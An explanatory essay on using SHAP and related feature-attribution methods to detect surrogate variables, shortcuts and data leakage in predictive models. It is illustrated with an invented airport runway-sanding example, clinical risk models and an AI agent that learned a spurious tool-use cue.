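# Using feature attributions to find surrogate variables and shortcuts in machine-learning models

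## How a model comes to rely on a stand-in for the real cause

A predictive model is a rule, fitted to past cases, that turns recorded inputs into a forecast, such as the chance that a patient will die in hospital or that an aircraft will land on a slippery runway. Fitting adjusts the rule until its forecasts come as close as possible to what happened in those cases. It does not check whether an input helps cause the outcome. An input only has to carry information about the outcome, and many inputs do so without causing it.

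An input often carries information about a cause that nobody recorded. A *hidden cause* is a factor that produces the outcome but is missing from the model's inputs or poorly measured by them. A *surrogate variable* is an input that predicts the outcome because it carries information about a hidden cause. *A Decision Support System for Safer Airplane Landings* (Midtfjord, De Bin and Huseby, 2021) uses the term for sand on the runways of Oslo Airport. Its model predicted a more slippery runway when crews had sanded, probably because crews sand when there is ice or snow. An *operational action*, such as sanding a runway or ordering a blood test, is something people do in response to a hazard and then record, so it appears among the inputs.

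A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts well in the training data but fails when conditions change, because nothing ties it to what the model's builders want it to detect. The term comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* applies it to decision rules that score well on standard benchmarks but do not carry over to harder conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them and fail on a cow at the beach.

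Analysts can look for this kind of reliance with a *feature attribution*, a score for each input that measures how much it contributed to a given prediction. A common version, the SHAP value, is the input's share of the difference between the forecast for that case and the model's average forecast. A positive score means that the input raised the forecast. A *summary plot* shows these scores for many cases. Each input has a row, and each case is a dot in that row. The dot's horizontal position gives the contribution, and its colour gives the input's value. If the dots for landings on sanded runways lie to the right of zero, the model raises its forecast of slipperiness when there is sand. Sand is spread to improve grip, so an engineer would question that result.

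### Ice, sand and slippery landings

Ice makes landings slippery, and it also leads crews to spread sand. In a causal diagram, one arrow runs from ice to the slippery landing and another from ice to sanding. A weaker arrow runs from sanding to the landing, because sand makes the landing less slippery. A model without ice among its inputs learns only the combination of the strong association created by ice and the small benefit of the sand. The association is stronger, so the model links sanding with slippery landings. Epidemiologists call ice in this position an unmeasured confounder.

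Some invented numbers make it concrete. Ice is present for 10% of landings. Crews sand 90% of the time when there is ice and 5% of the time when there is none. Landings are slippery 70% of the time on unsanded ice, 50% on sanded ice and 2% without ice, sand or no sand. Over 10,000 landings that gives:

| Runway | Landings | Slippery landings | Share slippery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice, sanded | 900 | 450 | 50% |
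| Ice, unsanded | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| No ice, sanded | 450 | 9 | 2% |
| No ice, unsanded | 8,550 | 171 | 2% |

Suppose the airport logs sand but not ice, and someone fits a model with sand as its only input. Of the 1,350 sanded landings, 459 were slippery, so the model predicts a 34% chance of a slippery landing when there is sand. Of the 8,650 unsanded landings, 241 were slippery, so it predicts 2.8% when there is none. Because sand is the only input, its SHAP value is the whole difference between each prediction and the 7% average. Sand raises the prediction for a sanded landing by 27 percentage points, and its absence lowers the prediction for an unsanded one by about 4 points.

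Yet sand does make landings less slippery. Sanding everywhere would leave 6.8% of landings slippery (half of the icy tenth, plus 2% of the rest), compared with 8.8% if there were no sanding. Both pairs of figures are correct, because the 34% describes only the landings that happened to take place on sand, two-thirds of which had ice underneath, while the 6.8% describes all landings if all of them had sand. If the model also had ice as an input, the conflict would disappear, because the model would lower its forecast from 70% to 50% for sand on ice and leave it unchanged for sand on a dry runway.

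*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the same reversal in PREDICT, a model of five-year cardiovascular risk built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes blood-pressure medication, the model predicts a risk of 11%. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. The likely explanation is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model does not include, led both to the prescription and to the later disease. The lower prediction is therefore not a reason to stop taking the medication.

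Simulations are useful because in real data the hidden cause is always partly a guess. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription, and withheld from the model how much each customer needed the product. In the simulation, a discount slightly raised the chance of renewal, but sales staff gave bigger discounts to customers who needed the product less. Discounts therefore stood in for low need, and the model's forecasts fell as discounts grew. Bug reports produced the opposite error. Running into a bug slightly lowered the chance of renewal and reporting one had no effect, but the model forecast more renewals from customers who reported bugs, because people who need a product use it heavily and bother to complain.

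That model relied on advertising as a stand-in for causes that were among its inputs. Advertising had no effect on renewal, but it tracked monthly usage and the time since the last upgrade, which both drove renewal. The fitting method favours simple models, and a model is simpler when it uses one column that summarises several causes instead of using each cause separately. So recording the real cause does not guarantee that the model will use it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, makes a related point about deep networks. Which features a network uses depends on how reliably they indicate the label and how easily the network can extract them, so it can favour a slightly less reliable feature that is easier to extract.

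An unexpected sign can also have causes other than a missing common cause. Van Geloven and colleagues discuss a study of more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom in which current smokers had a lower hazard of dying from covid-19 than non-smokers. This probably happened because the model included respiratory disease, which smoking causes, and may have attributed part of smoking's harm to that input. France nearly left smokers out of its shielding policies after policy-makers took the result to mean that smoking was protective. Selection can also produce a misleading sign. If inactive people and infected people are both more likely than others to install a covid-tracking app, exercise will look like a risk factor among its users.

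### When the crews change their habits

The sand model's forecasts stay accurate as long as crews keep sanding the way they did when the airport collected the data. Dillon and colleagues make the general point that predictive models rely on the implicit assumption that everyone will go on behaving the same way. A *policy shift* is a change in when people take an operational action, which changes what the action indicates about the hazard.

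Suppose the invented airport orders its crews to sand 90% of the time, whatever the weather. Sand then carries no information about ice, and 6.8% of landings on sanded runways are slippery, but the model still predicts 34% for them. The overall rate of slippery landings stays at 7%, because crews were already sanding 90% of icy runways and all the extra sand goes onto dry ones. The model's average forecast nevertheless rises from 7% to 31%.

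The model's underestimates are a bigger problem than its false alarms. If the airport runs out of sand, every landing takes place on an unsanded runway, and the true rate is 8.8%, but the model predicts 2.8% for each landing. Unsanded runways were safe in the old data mostly because they had no ice, and now they include every icy runway the airport has.

A bad winter has a milder effect. With ice on 30% of landings and the crews' habits unchanged, the true rates are 44% with sand and 5% without, against forecasts of 34% and 2.8%. The forecasts are too low, but sand still identifies the worse landings, and recalibration would correct the forecasts. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on systems that detect faked inputs, similarly distinguishes shortcut failure, which is selective, from the effect of ordinary data shifts, which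 degrade almost any model without showing that it relies on the wrong features. It treats fragility as a symptom of the dependency rather than its definition. A drop in performance is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but weak evidence of one.

The model may itself cause the policy shift. Van Geloven and colleagues describe a "prediction paradox" in which clinicians change their practice by basing treatment on a model's predictions, and the predictions made under the old practice may then stop being true. At the airport, a crew that trusts the 2.8% forecast for an unsanded runway might decide not to sand it.

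Dropping the operational action from the inputs removes the misleading sign, but the model's predictions still depend on past practice. A model with ice as its only input would predict 52% for an icy runway, which is the average over nine sanded runways and one unsanded. Without sand, the true figure is 70%. According to van Geloven and colleagues, the same weakness affects QRISK3, a British model of ten-year cardiovascular risk that doctors use when deciding on statins. Its developers ignored statins that patients started during the follow-up period, so a patient may appear to be at low risk partly because similar patients went on to take the drug.

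### Surrogates, shortcuts and leaks

A useful surrogate, a shortcut and a data leak can look identical on a summary plot because each is an input with a large attribution score and no plausible causal effect on the outcome. Distinguishing them matters because they need different fixes.

Sand at the invented airport is a surrogate, and forecasts based on it are accurate as long as practice stays stable, because landings on sand are slippery 34% of the time. It becomes a shortcut when the model is used where the link between sand and ice does not hold. *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction* (Bellamy, Hernán and Beam, 2022) defines a feature as a shortcut if at least one of the causal paths connecting it to the target in the training data is not conserved where the model will run. In the paper's example, a chest X-ray model for covid-19, clouded lungs are a sound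 feature because the infection clouds lungs in any hospital. A watermark from a hospital that treats many covid patients is a shortcut, because other hospitals have different watermarks or none. One of the paper's diagrams matches the sand case, with a common cause that links feature and target in training but not in deployment.

Under this definition, nobody can call an input a shortcut without first naming where the model will run. The same column of sanding records can be a decent surrogate at one airport and a shortcut at another that sands by timetable, because "surrogate" describes why an input predicts, while "shortcut" describes where its predictions hold. Bellamy and colleagues accept that the label depends on where the model runs, and add that only causal knowledge from experts can separate shortcuts from sound features, since both improve the fit to the training data.

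A model can learn a shortcut even when no hidden cause is involved. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a case in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. In training, factual questions came with an empty pair of answer tags, and the agent typically solved them by searching the web. Maths questions required it to run Python code. When the experimenters added the tags to a maths question, the agent searched the web. The tags had only appeared alongside factual questions in training and did not represent anything in the world.

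Leakage is a different sort of fault because it concerns when and why the input came to exist. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) define it broadly in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* as a spurious relationship between inputs and outcome that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. They found reports of it in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers. People confuse surrogates with a narrower form of leakage, in which an input is recorded after the outcome or because of it.

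Blood-pressure drugs can be a surrogate in one model and a record of the outcome in another. In PREDICT they are a surrogate, because doctors prescribed them for high blood pressure and the outcome, cardiovascular disease, lies years ahead. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) objected to a model that forecast new cases of hypertension within a year. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, its inputs included hypertension drugs. Doctors have usually diagnosed hypertension before they prescribe these, so either the input is not available for a new patient or the forecast is trivial. The sanding column could also partly record the outcome, if crews sometimes sand after a pilot complains of a slippery landing and the log records only the date.

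The problem is common in hospital data. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted deaths in hospital using only billing codes for diagnoses, which staff finalise after discharge. The codes included "brain death" and "encounter for palliative care". Of 92 published studies that predicted an outcome of a hospital stay from one widely used family of databases, 37 had used codes from that same stay as inputs.

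Some variables leak future information into a model gradually. *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection* examined models for use around the time of admission or catheter insertion. Seven final models used the number of days the catheter stayed in, which is unknown at insertion and keeps growing after the forecast. In one study, infected patients had 21 catheter days, compared with 7 for the others.

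How broadly to define leakage is debatable. *Label leakage unmasked*, a study of autism screening, includes any predictor derived from the target or causally downstream of it, and lists treatment decisions among the possible sources. The study's own case is clearly leakage, because the models' inputs included the questionnaire answers from which a scoring rule had produced the labels. But "causally downstream" is too broad for a general definition. Clouded lungs are downstream of covid-19, for example, and a diagnostic model should use them. A better test is whether the input already has that value when someone needs the prediction.

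Even that test leaves some cases unclear, because clinicians act on a suspicion before anyone confirms the disease. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* examined this problem by re-scoring a sepsis model on only the predictions made before clinicians took certain steps. Excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics made little or no difference. Under one definition of sepsis, excluding those made after the first order for a lactic acid test lowered the model's AUROC to 0.75. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing.) A second measure, which depends more on how many of the alarms are correct, rose with the same exclusion. Some of the model's ability to rank patients thus came from a period when a doctor may already have suspected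 sepsis. Predictions from that period are not strictly leakage, but they are less useful to the doctor.

### Why the intended use decides

Whether the sand model is faulty depends on what the airport uses it for. It is fine for warning tonight's pilots if the crews follow the usual sanding rules, but it would be a bad guide to whether the crews should sand.

Dillon and colleagues give the example of two teams in one company that use the same model. The finance team wants to estimate next year's revenue, and it should keep bug reports as an input because customers who report bugs do renew more often. The second team wants to find out what the company could do to retain customers, and the model leads it to a case for introducing more bugs. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar limit in clinical prediction, where models of how a disease unfolds can be excellent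 under the care that patients actually received and still fail to predict what a different treatment would do.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, disagree with the fairly common view that relying on operational records is cheating whatever the model's purpose. A radiologist wants to know who ordered a scan and why, and uses the answer, so they see no reason why a model should not do the same if it can infer such things from its inputs. They also doubt that removing every unstable pattern is a good remedy, because local practice shapes nearly everything in a medical record and removing all those patterns could ruin the model's performance.

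Lasko and colleagues discuss a well-known model of death from pneumonia, which gave patients with asthma a low risk because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. The model estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, but its developers wanted to know who could safely go home. Lasko and colleagues argue that the core problem was the mismatch between these two questions, and that adjusting the model's weight on asthma does not address it.

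A model's intended use is a weak safeguard unless somebody writes it down and later users read it. The pneumonia researchers stated their assumption, but people who later interpreted the work appear to have missed it. Van Geloven and colleagues observe that papers presenting new prediction models seldom specify how the predictions should support a treatment decision, and that reporting guidelines do not call for it. They want developers to specify the decision at the start. If the decision is about the treatment itself, the model should estimate the risk under each option, which requires causal assumptions and methods beyond ordinary model fitting. Leakage also has to be judged case by case. Kapoor and Narayanan do not divide illegitimate inputs into general sub-types because, they argue, whether an input is legitimate depends on the problem and takes domain knowledge to judge.

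### Why a good test score does not help

The standard check on a model is to set aside a random part of the data before fitting, then measure accuracy on it. This catches a model that has memorised its training cases, but it cannot catch the sand problem, because the landings set aside come from the same airport and years as the rest. Sanded landings will again be slippery about 34% of the time and unsanded ones about 2.8%, so the model will look perfectly calibrated.

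The model is still wrong about particular landings. It predicts 2.8% for the 100 landings on unsanded ice, where the true rate is 70%, and 34% for the 450 on sanded dry runways, where the true rate is 2%. These errors cancel out within the sanded group and within the unsanded group. Splitting the landings by ice would expose them, but the airport did not record which runways were icy.

Records of sand and slippery landings alone can't show whether sand causes slippery landings or prevents them, however much data there is or whatever score is computed from those two columns. A hypothetical second airport with no ice could have exactly the same records as the first. Its crews would scatter sand at random on 13.5% of landings, and the sand itself would raise the share that were slippery from 2.8% to 34%. Banning sand would cut slippery landings to 2.8% overall at this airport but raise them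 to 8.8% at the first.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network could solve the task by shape, by position, or, because the moons were smaller, by counting white pixels. Testing it on new pictures with the same layout could not show which rule it used. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had used position. The intended rule, they write, is "in the eye of the beholder", and nothing in the training pictures identified it.

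A model that relies on leaked information can also easily pass a test on held-out data. Ramadan and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976 on held-out admissions using their billing codes, better than published models that used far more of the patient record. The hypertension model that Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues criticised had even been tested more strictly, on unseen data from the following year. But later data from the same health system contain the same prescriptions, so that test could not have exposed the leak.

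The cost appears only when conditions change, and *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), on models that choose which algorithm to run on a problem, derives an expression for it. Let $h$ be the model's forecast, $y$ the outcome, and $\bar{h}$ the forecast averaged over the spurious input while the other inputs stay fixed. Then, with all averages taken under the new conditions,

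$$\mathbb{E}\left[(h-y)^2\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[(\bar{h}-y)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[(h-\bar{h})^2\right].$$

The last term measures how much the spurious input moves the forecast. It can never be negative, so under the new conditions relying on that input can only add error. The identity is exact when the spurious input carries no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs provide. If an input keeps some valid information, only the part that has lost its relation to the outcome adds error. Sand is an example, because it still prevents some slippery landings after the crews stop responding to the weather.

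At the invented airport, the sand model's mean squared error under the old practice is 0.054, compared with 0.065 for a flat forecast of 7% for every landing. Sand improves the forecast, so it is correct for the fitting procedure to keep it. When the airport is ordered to sand 90% of the time regardless of the weather, the sand model's error rises to 0.132, while the flat forecast's error stays at 0.065.

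## What attribution values can and cannot prove

A SHAP value can show that the sand model relies on sand, which a test on held-out landings cannot. What else the value proves depends on how the calculation handles correlated inputs such as sand and ice.

### The Shapley formula

SHAP values use a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The players here are the model's inputs, and the payout is the difference between the forecast for one case and the model's average forecast. The score for input $i$ is

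$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, $S$ is any group of them, possibly empty, that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the forecast when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The square bracket is how much the forecast changes when input $i$ becomes known after the inputs in $S$. That change can depend on which inputs are already known, so the formula averages it over every order in which the inputs can be revealed. The fraction is the share of those orders in which the inputs in $S$, and no others, come before $i$.

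The sand model has one input, so there is only one order, and the formula gives the familiar 0.34 − 0.07 = +0.27 for sand on a sanded runway. With two inputs, ice and sand, there are two orders, and each has a weight of one half:

$$\phi_{\text{sand}} = \tfrac12\,\bigl[v(\text{sand}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac12\,\bigl[v(\text{ice, sand}) - v(\text{ice})\bigr].$$

### Two ways to fill in a missing input

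The formula does not specify how to calculate $v(S)$. A model fitted on ice and sand cannot run with the ice column empty, so the analyst has to choose what to put there. *Interventional SHAP* keeps the known values, draws the rest from their overall distribution and averages the forecasts:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr].$$

*Conditional SHAP* draws the rest only from cases that match the known values:

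$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The choice makes no difference to a model with one input, but it matters once the airport also records ice. Suppose a new model forecasts 52% with ice and 2% without, regardless of the sand column, and a plane lands on sanded ice. In interventional SHAP, $v(\text{sand})$ is the average forecast over all landings, a tenth of which are icy. That average is 7%, the same as the forecast when neither input is known. Sand doesn't change the forecast when ice is known either, so sand scores 0 and ice gets the whole +0.45.

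For conditional SHAP, $v(\text{sand})$ is an average over sanded landings only. Two-thirds of those have ice, so the average forecast is 35%. Sand now scores half of 0.35 − 0.07, or about +0.14, although the model ignores it. Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026), in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*, derive the general rule. Let the model's forecast be $g(B)$, which depends on an input $B$ and not on a second input $R$. Once $B$ is known, $R$ cannot move the forecast, so the second bracket in the two-input formula is zero. The first bracket leaves

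$$\phi_R = \tfrac12\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[g(B) \mid R=r] - \mathbb{E}[g(B)]\bigr).$$

An unused input therefore gets a conditional score whenever its value changes what one would expect the model to forecast.

It is worth adding a model that uses both inputs correctly, with forecasts of 50% for sanded ice, 70% for unsanded ice and 2% for any runway without ice. For the same landing on sanded ice, the SHAP values of sand are:

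| Model | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Uses sand only | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Uses ice, ignores sand | 0 | +0.14 |
| Uses ice and sand correctly | −0.09 | +0.13 |

All three models have positive conditional scores for sand, but only the model without ice uses sand as a warning sign. An analyst looking at a conditional summary plot would have reason to suspect the last model, even though it has learned that sand helps. The interventional scores distinguish the three models.

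### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a causal argument for the interventional version. They distinguish between a feature of the real object and the number fed into the model. Ice on a runway leads to sanding, but typing "yes" into the sand column does not change the ice column, because the only causal relations inside the computer run from the inputs to the forecast. To measure an input's effect on the forecast, one should therefore set that input to a value and let the others vary as they usually do, as the interventional calculation does. This requires no knowledge of what causes what on the runway.

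Janzing and colleagues' simplest example has two yes/no inputs that are always equal and a model that copies the first and ignores the second. Conditional SHAP splits the credit equally between them, while interventional SHAP gives it all to the first. They also note that Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined it with conditional expectations but calculated the interventional version as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation was the right quantity and that later attempts to improve on it were a mistake.

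Their experiments add less than the argument does, because the test was circular. They tested both versions on linear models, taking an input's correct score to be its coefficient times its distance from its average. The interventional version did better, but for a linear model that formula is the interventional SHAP value.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the application. They fitted a linear model of death within five years to survey data on 25,535 Americans, using age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference but leaving out body-mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body-mass index a score of zero, which is true to the model. Conditional SHAP gave it a substantial score, which is true to the data, and reduced the scores of the model's inputs because body-mass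 index is correlated with them. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional SHAP could reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its developers left out, although they note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such surrogates.

Two further experiments support their view that each version has its uses. In the first, they modelled loan defaults and replaced up to ten of each applicant's highest-scoring inputs with average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they used interventional rather than conditional scores to choose the inputs, since changing an input that the model does not use has no effect. In the second, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional scores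 recovered more of the 40. Interventional scores also improved when the researchers switched to a model that spreads its weight over correlated genes, so some of the conditional scores' advantage came from making up for a poor choice of model.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) avoids the choice by splitting each conditional score into a direct part and a part that comes through correlated inputs. Its example is a court that uses a model of reoffending based only on past offences, in a population where past offences and race are correlated. A defendant should be able to see that the direct part for race is zero. For the airport model that uses ice and sand correctly, the method splits sand's +0.13 into about −0.01 directly and +0.14 through ice, a distinction the total doesn't show.

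Their example in favour of the indirect part is less convincing. A model predicts heart attacks from a high heart rate and does not use obesity, and they argue that obesity deserves some credit because losing weight could lower the heart rate. But losing weight could help in this way only because obesity affects heart rate. The calculation uses only the correlation, so it would give sand the same kind of credit, even though removing the sand does not melt the ice. The interventional version is the better default for finding out whether a model relies on an input.

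### What correlated inputs do to the scores

Mohseni and colleagues prove three results about conditional SHAP and one about interventional SHAP. One is the formula above for unused inputs, and another describes how credit is diluted. If $m$ inputs each reveal the same fact exactly and the model uses only one of them, conditional SHAP gives each input $1/m$ of the credit. Suppose the airport had five columns that each revealed whether there was ice. The model's +0.45 for ice would become five scores of +0.09, four of them for columns the model ignores. A strong dependency can therefore look minor on a summary plot, although adding up the five scores recovers the total.

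The sign of a conditional score can also reverse without any change to the model. In the formula for an unused input, the sign depends only on whether the value of $R$ goes with higher or lower forecasts in the data. Suppose the airport starts treating icy runways with chemicals, so that crews sand only 2% of them and still sand 5% of the others. Sanded runways are now less likely to be icy than unsanded ones. For the model that ignores sand, the conditional score of sand on a sanded runway changes from +0.14 to −0.01. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the model now uses sand differently, when it has never used sand.

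Interventional SHAP has a different weakness. It queries the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs. Mohseni and colleagues prove that whenever two groups of inputs are statistically dependent, filling in one independently of the other produces cases distributed differently from the real data. For example, to calculate the −0.09 in the table above, interventional SHAP fills in the sand column for an icy runway at the overall rate of 13.5%, although crews sand 90% of icy runways. It therefore compares the 50% forecast with an average of 67%, when the average for real icy runways is 52%.

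How much this matters depends on the question. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, warn that a model's forecasts are very uncertain where it had few training cases, but add that querying it there can be the right choice for studying how it responds outside the usual data. Someone looking for shortcuts often wants to know this. Unsanded ice is rare in the airport's records, but icy runways would normally be unsanded if the sand ran out. But the model learned its forecast for unsanded ice from just 100 landings.

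Mohseni and colleagues tested their claims on malware detectors, which classify Windows programs as harmful or harmless from features such as byte frequencies, text strings and file headers. The detectors were accurate, with AUROCs between 0.953 and 0.996 on three datasets. Measurements confirmed that the features were far from independent. In two of the datasets, byte frequencies, strings and a measure of the file's randomness were correlated. In the third, feature groups such as headers and imported functions were informative mainly in combination.

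Only one experiment, on one of the datasets, measured SHAP values. The researchers added exact copies of some inputs and measured how much of their total score the originals lost. In one type of detector, the originals lost 49.5% when 20 inputs were each copied once, very close to the 50% that the dilution result predicts. With up to 100 copies, the loss stayed at around 45%, whereas the formula predicts a loss approaching 100%. In the other type of detector, the losses were erratic, with some groups of inputs losing over 80% and others briefly gaining.

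Mohseni and colleagues explain these departures by how the detectors' decision trees choose between identical columns. That explanation makes sense only if the trees could use the copies, in which case some of the credit moved because the model had changed. So the experiment is good evidence that redundant columns dilute scores in practice, but it does not isolate the effect of conditional SHAP. The results on unused inputs, reversed signs and unrealistic combinations rest on the proofs, which are sound.

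Retraining can also change how inputs rank. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when inputs are correlated, no ranking can simultaneously reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and order every input without ties. If two inputs are interchangeable, one training run may favour the first and the next run the second, so their order can flip half the time. The paper reports unstable attributions in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models reduces the flips to under 1%, but leaves interchangeable inputs tied. An analyst who checks only the top few inputs of one fitted model could easily miss a surrogate that would have ranked first in another.

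### Suppressor variables

An input can also get a large score, with a misleading sign, because it helps the model to interpret another input. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. In their simulation,

$$\text{glucose} = 85 + 0.4 \times \text{carbohydrates} + 40 \times \text{diabetes} + \text{noise},$$

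where diabetes is 1 for patients who have it and 0 for the rest. A reading of 125 is typical of a patient with diabetes who ate nothing, and equally typical of a healthy patient who ate 100 units of carbohydrate. A good model therefore lowers its forecast of diabetes as the size of the breakfast goes up. On a summary plot, carbohydrates appear to protect against diabetes, although in this simulation breakfast has no connection with who has the disease.

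The negative score comes from comparing breakfasts among patients with the same glucose reading. Glucose is a collider, a variable with two separate causes, and holding it fixed creates an association between them. If a big breakfast already explains the high reading, diabetes is less likely. This happens even though nothing is wrong with the model and there is no hidden cause. Interventional SHAP does not prevent it, because the model really does use carbohydrates in this way. Martin and Haufe credit Haufe and colleagues (2014) with observing that even linear models give weight to suppressors, and Wilming and colleagues (2023) with showing that many popular attribution methods are susceptible to them.

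One remedy is to score each input separately by comparing the average outcome for cases that share its value with the average for all cases. Breakfast then scores zero. But this method misses information that exists only in combinations of inputs. If an outcome occurs when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads, the two coins together determine it, but each scores zero because knowing one coin's result doesn't help predict the outcome.

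Martin and Haufe's own remedy, cc-Shapley (the letters stand for "causal context"), keeps the combinations but changes how the other inputs enter the calculation. It treats them as if someone had set them to their values, instead of having observed them:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid X_j, \mathrm{do}(S)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(S)\bigr].$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $X_j$ is the input being scored and $\mathrm{do}(S)$ means setting the inputs in $S$. If we set a patient's glucose to 125 ourselves, we can't infer anything from it about breakfast or diabetes, so the spurious association disappears and breakfast scores zero. In a second simulation, conventional Shapley values made a high body-mass index look protective against diabetes, and cc-Shapley gave it the expected sign.

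cc-Shapley needs a causal diagram of how all the variables affect each other, and it assumes that the diagram includes every common cause. The airport that does not record ice violates that assumption. The method also was not designed to remove the association between sand and slippery landings. Even with ice in the data and a correct diagram, sand on an icy runway would keep its conditional score of +0.13, because the method still treats sand as observed. Analysts looking for surrogates should not expect cc-Shapley to do more than correct for suppressors.

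### What the impossibility theorems assume

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the interventional version can be unreliable even as a description of the model. They ask how the forecast responds when one input of a particular case changes by a limited amount, for example whether the forecast rises, falls or stays the same.

The main theorem applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the forecast and the average forecast. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if an input whose effect is separate from those of all other inputs gets the score it would get alone. Interventional SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks. (Caraker and colleagues describe the paper as proving that completeness and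 linearity cannot coexist, which is wrong, since the paper itself proves that SHAP has both.)

The proof works by changing the model far away from the case being explained. Suppose a model's only input is the depth of sand in millimetres, and its forecast is 30% at the depth in question. The SHAP value for depth is then 30% minus the average forecast over all depths. Changing the model only at depths far from this one can make the average 10%, which gives a SHAP value of +0.20, or 30%, which gives a value of zero. Both values are possible whether the forecast rises, falls or stays flat near the original depth, so neither shows which it does.

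The theorem expresses this in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of local behaviour. The test's sensitivity is its rate of correct detections for the least favourable model with the behaviour, and its specificity is the rate of correct rejections for the least favourable model without it. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which is no better than ignoring the model and tossing a coin.

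The result assumes that the input can vary continuously around the case, and that the comparison data include values outside the range in question but within a wider interval around it. Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof would work for inputs with more than a few distinct values. The result also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and the common methods recover linear models correctly. The proof does not cover conditional SHAP, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result there and leave it to future work.

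The theorem therefore does not cover a yes/no record of sand. If the effect of such an input does not depend on other inputs in the model, its interventional score always has the right sign, because the average contribution lies between the contributions of "yes" and "no". The right sign is not guaranteed for temperature or the hours since the last sanding in a flexible model.

The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't show how SHAP performs on typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the SHAP score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time for a simple family of curved one-input models with randomly chosen coefficients. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could show if the forecast would rise or fall, and if it was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing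 in almost all of these tests. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

The paper instead proposes testing the model directly, by changing the input and recalculating the forecast many times. If there is a limit on how steeply the forecast can change, enough queries will find any sensitivity above a chosen size. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that checking ten inputs together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, could take about 20,000 queries, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A single yes/no column needs only two forecasts per case, one with sand and one without, so it is hard to justify relying on a SHAP value alone.

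### Describing the model

A common reply to criticism of SHAP is that attributions are supposed to describe the model, not the world. An example from Molnar and colleagues shows why this is useful. They generated 20 inputs and an outcome at random, then fitted a model that overfit the noise. A method that measures how much each input helps on test data rated all 20 as irrelevant, while interventional SHAP showed which ones the model was using. The SHAP result is more useful for finding shortcuts, because a model can rely on an input that doesn't help it predict new data.

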